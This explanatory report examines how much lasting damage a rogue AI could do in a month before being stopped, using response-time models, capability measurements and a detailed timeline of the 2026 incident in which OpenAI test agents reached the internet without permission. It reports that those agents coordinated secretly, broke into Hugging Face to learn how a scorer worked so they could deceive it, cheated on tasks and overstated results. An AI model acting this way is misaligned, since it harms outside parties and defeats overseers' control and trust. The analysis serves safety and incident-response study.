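# Whether a month's head start is enough for an AI system to do lasting damage before law and society respond

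## What a month's head start means and what counts as lasting damage

A month's head start means that a month passes between an AI system's first harmful act and the day people stop it. In that time, somebody has to notice that something is wrong, find out which system is behind it, and get a decision from whoever has the power to shut it down. Engineers then have to carry out the shutdown. Legislatures mostly move more slowly than any of these people. The question is whether society can repair what the system did during that month or will live with the consequences for years.

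In an invented case, a hospital group uses an AI system to maintain its patient records. On 1 March the system starts rewriting old entries without being asked. On 13 March a doctor notices that a patient's allergies are missing from the file. Technicians trace the change to the AI system on 18 March, the director orders a shutdown on 24 March, and the last copy of the system stops running on 31 March. The hospital's backup software keeps each copy of the records for three weeks and then overwrites it. A clean copy therefore still exists when the doctor notices the problem and when the technicians find its source, but the software overwrites it around 21 March, while the director is still deciding what to do.

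The system in this story is an AI agent, meaning an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using computers and other tools, with little human supervision. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines the term in nearly the same way. The system is also a rogue AI, meaning one that acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it, whether or not it has malice or a plan. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) reserves "rogue AI" for a system that intentionally undermines human control, and treats accidents as a separate class. That distinction matters for choosing a countermeasure because an adversary, unlike most accidents, adapts to what people do. The broad definition is enough for measuring how much time people have.

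Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" for situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. A rogue AI does not by itself meet that definition. The hospital's case doesn't meet it, because the hospital regains control within a month at modest cost. The case comes closer to the looser definition in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), which requires human oversight to have failed to constrain the system but sets no condition about the cost of recovery. Under either definition, regaining control does not necessarily repair the damage, since on 31 March the hospital has full control of its computers but no longer has its records.

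### How the time adds up

The head start is the time from the AI system's first harmful act to the moment an effective stop takes hold. The response time is the sum of the times that people need for each step towards that stop:

response time = detection + attribution + decision + execution

Detection ends when someone able to act learns that something harmful is happening. Attribution means finding out which system is responsible and whose it is. Then someone with authority decides to stop the system, and others carry out the decision. In the hospital, these four steps take 12, 5, 6 and 7 days, for a total of 30. The head start equals the response time if the first attempt to stop the system works. If it fails, the head start continues while people try again.

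AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, a 2024 wiki page on one route to existential risk, compares the problem to stopping a car. The car keeps moving until the driver reacts, so even perfect brakes may not stop it in time. Similarly, speeding up only one stage of the response to an AI system may not be enough. A monitoring tool that caught the rewriting on the first day would cut the hospital's delay by 12 days, but 18 would remain.

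Decision gets its own term because it is easy to overlook. The steps that Gruetzemacher adapts from computer security include detection, verification, containment (preventing a system from causing further harm), neutralisation and recovery, but no separate step for deciding what to do. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) reports that human decisions and approvals typically take up most of the response time in a cyber incident, while automated analysis can finish in under a minute. Decisions about AI could well take longer. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, which leaves officials to argue about the threshold while the system is still running.

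To attribute an ordinary cyber intrusion, investigators ask who did it. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) points out that when an AI agent is involved, they must also ask whether the system is pursuing goals its makers never intended, is under a criminal's control, or is operating normally in unusual circumstances, or whether the incident is a publicity stunt. The answer affects whom to call and what to switch off.

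The four steps don't always happen one after another. Defenders can sometimes stop an attack before they know its source. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on the July 2026 intrusion at the AI platform, reported that the intruder had been removed while the AI model behind it was still unknown. When steps overlap, adding up their durations overstates the response time. But stopping one attack protects only one victim. The AI system may go on causing harm elsewhere until someone finds it, and in that case the head start has not ended.

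### When the clock starts

The head start begins with the harmful act, which can come long before any visible harm. In the hospital case, twelve days passed before anyone saw a wrong entry, and a slower or subtler change might have gone unnoticed for a year. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026), loss of control will probably emerge gradually in most cases. Gruetzemacher warns that some incidents could move faster than people can make decisions. Both can be true, and an incident that starts gradually and then speeds up would be worst for anyone who counts the head start from the first headline.

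The date of the first harmful act depends on what counts as harm. In the events that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, agents had by 26 May obtained internet access that their developer never intended, according to OpenAI. That was more than six weeks before they broke into another company's systems. The first harmful act was therefore in May if unauthorised access counts as harm, or in July if harm requires an outside victim. The earlier date is more useful for planning, because stopping the agents then would have prevented everything that followed. The early period also matters because, according to Somani and colleagues, containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk.

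"Head start" also commonly means a lead in capability over other AI systems. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), an analysis of how countries might verify a pause in AI development, measures this lead by the time a follower would need to catch up. The lead can shrink even while both sides keep their promises, because computing power keeps growing during the pause. In the paper's calibrated example, it falls from 12 months at the start to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 after two.

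Unless the context makes clear that it means a lead in capability, "head start" refers to the time an AI system has before it is effectively stopped. A system can have one kind of head start without the other. A system a year ahead of its rivals has no time to act if its operators can switch it off within the hour, and a mediocre system that nobody is watching may have months. The two occur together in extreme scenarios, where an undetected system uses its time to build what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to gain complete world domination.

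### What makes damage last

Damage is lasting if it meets any one of three tests.

- It cannot be undone. Deaths belong here, and so does the destruction of the only copy of something.
- It keeps going after its cause has stopped, as an epidemic does.
- It can be undone, but the repair takes years.

Whether damage counts as lasting does not depend on its size. A theft of billions that banks reverse within a week does not last, while the hospital's much smaller loss is permanent. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar line between severity, which covers how many people a scenario affects and how badly, and persistence. Persistence covers both how hard it is to keep the AI system from doing further harm and how hard it is to interrupt the harmful process it has already started. The paper compares interrupting that process to stopping a row of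 falling dominoes partway, which is a different task from standing the fallen ones up again.

Persistence in their sense therefore matches the second test and leaves out the other two, which are about the fallen dominoes. It also proved hard to measure. Stix and colleagues drew 40 loss-of-control scenarios from 130 works, but only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. They used that estimate for both severity and persistence because they had nothing better, and they acknowledge that a severe harm need not be a persistent one. Their chart therefore cannot show whether a very costly event would also be long-lasting, and it would place an irreversible harm that did little economic damage among the least severe and least persistent.

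The second test must also distinguish harm that is complete within the month from harm that the AI system has only set in motion by then. The harm from the overwritten records is complete, because someone could list every one of them on day 30. Suppose instead that an AI system helps to release a contagious disease on day 29. A count on day 30 might find a handful of sick people and no deaths, but switching off the system would not change the course of the outbreak. For this kind of harm, only the release has to happen within the month, even if the damage is not visible or has not yet occurred when the month ends.

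### What a delay costs

The worry about speed, as AI Impacts sets it out, is that people need time to notice problems, understand them and choose a response. If AI makes events move too fast for this, people no longer have meaningful control over the outcome. AI Impacts also lists the objection that AI is likely to speed up the detection of dangers and the response to them as well. If both the harm and the response accelerate, one has to compare their speeds.

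Growth by doubling makes the comparison concrete. Let N0 be the number of computers that a malicious program has infected at the start, and let d be the doubling time, the number of days in which the total becomes twice as large. After t days the number is

N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/d)

If the number of infected computers doubles every 3 days, it doubles ten times in a month and grows by a factor of 1,024, so 100 infected computers become 102,400. If it doubles every 30 days, 100 become 200. The table shows the growth if the spread is stopped on day 15 and on day 30.

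| Doubling time | Growth by day 15 | Growth by day 30 | Reduction from stopping on day 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 32-fold | 1,024-fold | 32-fold |
| 10 days | 2.8-fold | 8-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 30 days | 1.4-fold | 2-fold | 1.4-fold |

Halving the response time greatly reduces the final number for the fast process but has much less effect on the slow one. Saving s days divides the final number by 2^(s/d), where d is the doubling time in days. At a doubling time of 3 days, each day of delay adds about 26 per cent to the total; at 30 days it adds a little over 2 per cent. Saving a day of deliberation helps as much as saving a day of searching, because the formula doesn't depend on which step of the response is shortened. In the fast process, about 97 per cent of the month's new infections come in the second half, so people who judge the danger on day 15 by what they can see will badly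 underestimate it.

All this holds only while growth continues at the same rate, which it rarely does for long. A spreading program eventually runs out of vulnerable computers. Suppose only 3,200 machines are open to infection, and growth slows along the standard logistic curve as fewer remain uninfected. Starting from 100, the program reaches about 1,625 machines by day 15 and 3,106 by day 30. Stopping it on day 15 instead of day 30 cuts the total by a factor of 1.9, compared with 32 under unlimited growth. Halving the response time can therefore achieve very little if it was already far too long.

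Defenders can also reduce the danger considerably before they are able to stop the program completely. If they lengthen its doubling time from 3 days to 10 on day 15, its growth by day 30 is about 91-fold, less than a tenth of what it would have been at the original rate.

Some harm is done in a single act, such as deleting an archive or publishing a dangerous secret. It does not grow over time, so the curve does not apply to it. A response can prevent this harm only if it comes before the act. If the act happens on the first day, a response that takes 2 days is as useless as one that takes 29.

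### Why a month

A month is a useful test period because most cyberattacks and some emergency orders take less time than that, while most new laws and vaccines take longer. Nothing about AI systems makes thirty days a natural limit, but a much shorter or longer period would be less useful, because nearly every institution would fail to respond within an hour and almost any harm could unfold within ten years.

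The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also uses a one-month deadline. It aims to detect the diversion of nuclear material within one month if the material is unirradiated and directly usable in a weapon, within three months if it is directly usable but irradiated, and within a year if it would need more extensive conversion first. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the principle behind these goals, which is that detection time should roughly match the time a state would need to turn the material into weapon components. The one-month figure is not evidence about AI, but the principle of setting each deadline by the speed of the harm still applies. *Agreements Have a Clock* shows that a fixed deadline can become too long as the danger speeds up. A one-year standard for responding to a secret advance suits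 the beginning of a pause, but a year later it allows a response that comes after the follower has overtaken the leader.

The hospital had about 21 days to respond before its last clean backup expired, so a month was about nine days too long. A hospital that kept its backups for a year could have taken all of March to respond and still recovered everything.

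## How much work an AI system can do in a month

An AI system can do more work in a month than a person because it thinks faster, doesn't rest and can run as many copies at once. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, counts a month of full-time human work as 167 hours. A computer can run without rest for all 720 hours of a thirty-day month, so a system that thought at human speed would still do 4.3 times as much.

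According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are also typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete successfully, partly because they often write a program in one go and look fewer things up. The speed varies with the model and the task. According to OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, that model takes about 40 minutes per task on a set of office jobs done on a computer, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol takes about 75 minutes.

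If "several" means seven, the combined effect of speed and lack of rest is that one agent could do 30 months of a person's thinking in a month, and a hundred copies could do 250 years' worth. Those totals greatly overstate what would get done, because some of the thinking fails, all of it costs money, and much of it has to happen in a fixed order or wait for something else to happen.

### Thinking and waiting

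In its simplest form, the time a project takes is

time to finish = (sequential thinking ÷ speed-up) + waiting that cannot be shortened

In sequential thinking, each step depends on the result of the one before. The formula measures it in the days a person would need at a normal working pace. Waiting is time that passes at the same rate for everyone, such as the time it takes for a parcel to arrive, concrete to set or an official to answer a letter.

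A plan that needs 300 days of sequential thinking and 25 days of waiting would take 35 days at a 30-fold speed-up, because the thinking shrinks to 10 days while the waiting stays the same. If the plan needed 200 days of waiting, it would take 210 days.

| Waiting in the plan | At human speed | 30-fold speed-up | 300-fold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 days | 325 days | 35 days | 26 days |
| 200 days | 500 days | 210 days | 201 days |

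Neither version fits into a month at 30-fold speed. The version with 25 days of waiting would just fit at 60-fold speed. The other version takes 210 days at 30-fold speed, and 200 of those are waiting, so no speed-up would bring it close to a month. Making the system ten times faster would save only 9 days.

The formula assumes that each period of thinking or waiting starts only after the previous one ends, which a good planner will try to avoid. Someone who needs three parts, each with a 25-day delivery, can order them all on the first day and wait 25 days instead of 75. The planner can also think during the wait. If all ten days of thinking in the shorter plan could happen then, the plan would take 25 days and fit into the month after all.

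### What copies add

The formula doesn't include the number of copies because extra copies don't speed up sequential thinking, where each step needs the result of the one before. Copies help with work that can be divided, such as a thousand separate maths problems that take an hour each. METR counts those as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could take one each. It contrasts them with debugging a complicated program, where each fix exposes new problems that only someone who knows what has already failed can understand.

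Suppose that the plan with 25 days of waiting also requires reading documents that would take one person 3,000 days. A single agent working 30 times as fast as a person needs 100 days for the documents and 135 for the whole plan. A hundred copies can read the documents in a day, so the plan takes 36 days. With a thousand copies, it takes 35.1. Computer engineers call this pattern Amdahl's law, because the part of a job that can't be divided soon limits how much extra workers can shorten the whole.

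Copies can also make repeated attempts at the same task, though attempts by the same model are far from independent. If they were independent, five copies of an agent that succeeds half the time would have a 97 per cent chance of at least one success. But on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Adding copies would probably do little for the tasks on which it always failed.

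Failed attempts slow an AI system less when it can detect them quickly. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an agent that spent about two days looking for ways to speed up the training of a small language model. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together gave an improvement of about 11 per cent. The failure rate of 97 per cent hardly mattered, because each test took minutes and gave a numerical result. At one attempt a day, the same search would have taken almost two years.

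The more steps a task has, the more likely it is to fail. If each of ten steps succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the whole task succeeds about 11 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, that rises to about 90 per cent. An agent that notices and corrects its mistakes can succeed more often, but in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues still listed recovery from basic errors in long workflows as a weakness of leading systems.

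### How long a task a model can complete

The best-known measure of how much a model can do by itself is METR's time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. To find it, METR pays professionals to work through most of its software tasks and times them, then gives the model six attempts at each task. It fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

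P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and h is the time horizon, the value of t at which the chance of success is one half. The parameter b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer.

The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can complete. METR has repeatedly corrected the many readers who take it for the length of time an AI can work on its own. A model with a ten-hour horizon might need only an hour or two for a task that takes a person ten hours, and then start on another.

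In June 2026, METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. That estimate counts cheating as failure, and Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. If cheating counts as success, the estimate rises above 270 hours. If METR discards the attempts that involved cheating, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of these estimates robust, and it considers its task suite unreliable for measuring horizons above 16 hours.

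How cheating is scored matters when judging what an AI system could do with a month's head start. A system that gets its result by breaking the rules fails METR's test, but it could still do damage that way. The lowest estimate may therefore be too low for this purpose. The highest estimate is no better, because a loophole in a test environment may not exist anywhere else.

In METR's newest results, dated 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report that models are also getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still growing exponentially; on the earlier plot, the time horizon doubled every four months. Models did less well at work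 that calls for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

If the horizon doubles every four months, it would grow from 11.3 hours in June 2026 to 167 hours, a month of human work, in the autumn of 2027. METR's older extrapolation, based on a long-run trend of one doubling every six to seven months, gave 2030. Neither date deserves much confidence. METR's tasks are also self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months involve working with others, so it isn't clear how well a system with a one-month horizon would do on such a project.

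The time-horizon scale is also uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where a model operates a computer by looking at the screen.

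Inside AI companies, the tasks that models complete reliably are much shorter than METR's benchmark suggests. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI. Models succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take a person about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the models' favour for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark suggest tasks 33 to 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to the problem, and they may need up to ten times as long as an expert who knows it well. That leaves a factor of three or four to be explained by the messiness of real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none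 met the group's standard for its own employees.

### A broken signature scheme and a failed invention

Some individual results have been far better than the averages. HAWK is a method for making digital signatures, which prove that a message or website is genuine, and it was designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. For the smallest version, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to attack, and HAWK was not yet in use.

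Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). One researcher, who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, gave occasional advice, such as how to keep track of ideas. Several copies of the model worked at once. One copy dismissed the decisive idea as infeasible, but another took it up and made it work.

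The reviewers didn't work on HAWK full time for two years, and nobody knows how many hours they did spend, so dividing two years by 60 hours doesn't give the speed-up. At the same rate, a month of uninterrupted work would cover twelve projects of this size and cost $1.2 million. A rogue AI would have to get that money or computing power, though the sum is small for a large company or a successful thief.

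HAWK suited the model unusually well. The goal was clear, the literature was available, and the model could run its attack to see whether it worked. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that the attack extends well-known tools and contains no fundamentally new mathematics.

Anthropic's second result was harder to check. In about a week, Mythos Preview improved the best known attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The attack is far too demanding to run, so nobody could confirm it that way. Two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. An AI system acting on its own could skip that month of checking, but it would then be acting on results that might be wrong.

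*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more open-ended task that Epoch AI set in October 2026. The group asked two models to invent a new technique for improving a language model after its initial training. It compared their results with a method that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. Each model had no internet access and 3,000 hours on specialised AI chips, equivalent to about four chips running for a month.

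GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain. A more generous assessment puts the figure at 35 per cent, but Sol's technique also slowed training considerably and seems to have come from existing work. Claude Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models that had probably seen the human method in training did better but still fell short of it, so a lack of ideas was only part of the problem.

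More time does not always help with such work. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes a test in which agents had six days to answer research questions from two unpublished papers. The papers' authors reviewed both agents' results and rejected them. The agents had run hundreds of experiments without help, but they had trouble abandoning ideas that weren't working. Both agents spent less than half their budget, and one declared itself finished seven hours early.

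The contrast between HAWK and Epoch AI's test is somewhat unfair to both sides. Anthropic published attacks that worked, and outsiders can't tell how many attempts failed. Epoch AI compared its models with a human success, although most human research ideas also fail. The two tests also used different models, and Owen and Bye expect newer ones to keep improving quickly. Still, METR's November results show the same contrast within a single set of tests, so the choice of examples probably doesn't explain all of it.

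An AI system can therefore get much more done in a month on well-specified tasks than on open-ended ones. When it can easily check its own work, it can use its speed and many copies of itself to make hundreds of attempts and keep whatever succeeds. Without such a check, it may spend the month on a bad idea and never find out. When people supply the judgement it lacks, AI can speed up research considerably. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, mostly because of AI. A rogue AI would have to do without human judgement or obtain it by deception.

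### The argument from speed

AI Impacts distinguishes several versions of the general worry about speed. AI systems may act much faster than the people they replace, and companies may develop new AI systems faster than anyone has developed comparable technologies. AI may also speed up the invention of other things, such as weapons, or make technology change society faster. In each version, people can lose control even if no AI system plans to take it from them.

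The model took about a week to produce the AES result, and people took nearly a month to check it. A company that insisted on understanding every such result before letting the system continue would spend four-fifths of its time checking. A competitor that didn't insist on this would move five times as fast, so companies would be under strong pressure to let their systems continue unchecked.

The main reply is that slow steps hold up real projects. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by researchers behind the six-day test, lists limited computing power and the need for data from real-world experiments as possible bottlenecks in AI research. It adds that some bottlenecks become apparent only as progress continues. For example, few people worried about electricity for data centres before companies began spending hundreds of billions of dollars on them.

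This reply works well against the versions about weapons and social change, because factories, field trials and elections involve a lot of waiting. It is weaker against the version in which AI systems act faster than people, because a system that works only on computers may have to wait for almost nothing.

The amount of waiting also depends on which plan the system chooses. A system that expected people to stop it within a month would prefer a plan with 25 days of waiting to one with 200. Slow steps are therefore a reliable safeguard only if every plan that could do lasting damage contains one, even if most projects do. A slow step also helps the people responding only if they notice something in the meantime, and a parcel on its way to a warehouse wouldn't alarm anyone.

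AI Impacts lists other objections, including that deliberate steering may never have mattered much to the survival of civilisations, and that the argument would justify worry about many technologies. Both are reasons to doubt that speed will lead to human extinction, but they have little bearing on the narrower question of whether an AI system can do lasting damage before anyone stops it.

AI could also speed up the response, but it would shorten only the time spent thinking. Suppose a response takes 30 days, of which people spend 10 thinking and 20 waiting for approvals, meetings and deliveries. With AI that thinks 30 times as fast, the response still takes a little over 20 days. To shorten it further, someone would have to change the rules on who must approve what.

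## How long it takes to notice an AI system's actions and trace them

In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI first reached the internet without permission 55 days before the company realised that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Both companies later published detailed timelines, so this is the best available case for measuring how long each step takes between an AI system's first harmful act and its discovery.

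The first episodes happened while OpenAI was training experimental models. The later ones happened during ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran the test on computers it meant to isolate from the internet, and it switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since 26 May |
|---|---|---|
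| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission | 0 |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert; the test run continues | 32 |
| 4 July | The agents' activity overloads an internal software service, which goes down | 39 |
| 7 July | After repairs, OpenAI resumes its security tests | 42 |
| 9 July | Agents begin attacking systems outside OpenAI | 44 |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | 46 |
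| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts the agents off | 48 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | 51 |
| 19 July | A new alert reaches OpenAI, which starts stopping the tests | 54 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion | 55 |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | 56 |

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the actions the agents took from 9 to 13 July, according to a summary reproduced in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Daily figures in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) show that 44 per cent of those actions fell on 11 July, the day the agents got in.

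The attacks were traced to the agents 11 days after the first outside attack and 7 days after Hugging Face cut off the intruder. During those 7 days, the agents went on attacking OpenAI's own research network. The head start therefore lasted at least 54 days counted from the unauthorised internet access, or at least 10 counted from the first outside attack.

The choice between these starting dates is not entirely clear. OpenAI says that on 26 May, agents also used other people's Hugging Face accounts to create files and a small web application there. The company found no link between this and the July intrusion, but the agents were already misusing an outside service in May.

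### Why the early signs did not lead to a stop

An internal team at OpenAI saw early signs of trouble around 26 May, when it noticed agents using the internet without permission and leaving each other messages on a shared software service. On 27 June, staff investigated a monitoring alert and traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. The staff on call then advised that there was no need to stop it.

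By that day, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI had noticed that something unusual was happening and had largely traced it, down to the test behind it, but had not decided to stop the test.

Staff responded much more forcefully to the outage of 4 July. They found that someone had gained administrator access to the software service, so they took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. The rebuilt service came online early on 6 July, and less than two days later agents were using it to reach the internet again. OpenAI had closed one weakness, but the agents found another. The security team had treated the outage as a problem with the software and allowed the agents to resume their work.

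One reason for this was that the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the agents' message board or understand its importance, although another team had seen it in May. OpenAI also admits that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, so it may be unclear which team should respond. The hacking test probably made matters worse, because an agent that attacks software during such a test can look as if it is doing its job.

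OpenAI also had a monitoring system that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run on these tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved the system using its knowledge of this incident. Such monitoring will become less useful if models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

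An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and they may not have. After the alert of 27 June, the run continued because staff were unsure. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Several of Hugging Face's security tools also produced alerts during the attack, but according to noze, nobody connected them or raised their priority in time. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by the company's engineers, explains that thousands of failed attempts hid the successful ones, according to extracts posted by skybrian. The break-in also began on a Saturday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

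### How OpenAI found out that it was responsible

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI asked it, as a customer, whether the attacker had taken any of OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not suspect its own agents.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's internal network. This alert led to the answer, although it concerned something else. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and one agent solved the actual test problem three minutes before the shutdown began.

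While investigating, OpenAI found credentials for Hugging Face among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to revoke them. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them because the attacker had used them, and the two companies then realised they were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face had also found the address of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account.

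This discovery depended partly on luck. The activity that set off the alert on 19 July played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, and if the agents had stopped after 13 July, there might have been no alert. Hugging Face might still have traced the server address to OpenAI, but how long that would have taken is unclear. It also helped that the agents ran on computers belonging to a company willing to identify itself. An AI system running on stolen or rented computers might have no such owner.

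### How many agents took part, and why

Hugging Face first described its attacker as a single autonomous agent system. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the fullest account of what was behind the attack. Two of them work at METR and the third is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 records of agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning.

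OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July. Roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 per cent of those involved ran on an experimental model intended only for internal research, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found instead that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could deceive it. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. They had worked out how to produce the correct answers by cheating, but they believed the scorer would read their records and reject those answers. OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had got its answer, so the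 agents could have submitted the answers they already had and received full marks.

Impossible tasks seem to have contributed a great deal. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. But some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from copying private data.

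The investigation found that many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at once around 01:30 UTC on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process shut them down, but they don't know which. Activity on the message board had therefore already fallen considerably when Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents the next day. A response time calculated from the cut-off alone may overstate how much the defenders did to end the attack.

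OpenAI set the period the investigation covered and agreed its seven questions with the investigators. It could also remove non-public information from their report, although they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the cuts they point out. The three investigators had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, at a cost of about $400,000, even though agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. They caught errors in its work and expect that others remain. The numbers of agents and messages are fairly reliable, but the account of the agents' motives depends more heavily on examples the model selected.

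This explanation was published on 26 August, 37 days after OpenAI had traced the attack to its agents. Finding out which system was responsible was much quicker than finding out why it had acted. People responding to an attack can't easily predict what a system will do next if they don't know what it is trying to do.

### A long head start without lasting damage

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private collections of source code and took credentials for the company's cloud accounts, internal network and messaging system. According to OpenAI, they went from running commands on one server to having administrator access to several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

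The harm to others was limited. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents had opened was five datasets connected with security tests. It found no tampering with its public models and datasets, and its published software was clean. The agents gained the ability to change its source code and proposed a change as an experiment, but that change never reached a product.

Cleaning up still took a lot of work. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, reports that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because its staff couldn't distinguish leftover test code from real malicious software. OpenAI rebuilt part of its research network and paused some training. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

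Almost none of this meets the tests for lasting damage. The companies could replace credentials and rebuild servers in weeks, and the intrusion did not keep spreading after the agents stopped. The exception is the copied private data, some of which agents placed in public datasets, because nobody can undo a leak. But much of that data was test solutions, which lose their value once public and which their owners can replace.

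The damage was small mainly because doing more would not have helped the agents. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's investigation, as saying that the agents ran every destructive command to the company's cloud services only as a simulation. With the same access, a system trying to delete or corrupt data could probably have done far more harm in the same two and a half days. The case shows that an AI system can get a head start of more than a month, but it is weak evidence that a more destructive system would do little damage in that time.

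### How long human intruders go unnoticed

Companies are often slow to notice human intruders as well. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, publishes yearly figures on dwell time, the time an intruder spends in a computer system before being detected. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives a worldwide median of 14 days for the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before.

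In such a typical case, detection alone takes almost half of a month, leaving 16 days to identify who is responsible, decide on a response and carry it out. For espionage, the median time to detection was 122 days, so most spies had more than a month's head start. One kind of malicious software used by spies went undetected for nearly 400 days.

| Case | Time before detection |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | At most about 2.5 days |
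| Median intrusion, 2025 | 14 days |
| OpenAI, from first internet access to the alert of 27 June | 32 days |
| OpenAI, from first internet access to the alert of 19 July | 54 days |
| Median espionage case, 2025 | 122 days |

Hugging Face did well by this standard. OpenAI's figures are harder to compare, because the agents were supposed to be on its network and only their behaviour was unauthorised. OpenAI's figure is also arguably close to zero, since a team saw some of that behaviour in May.

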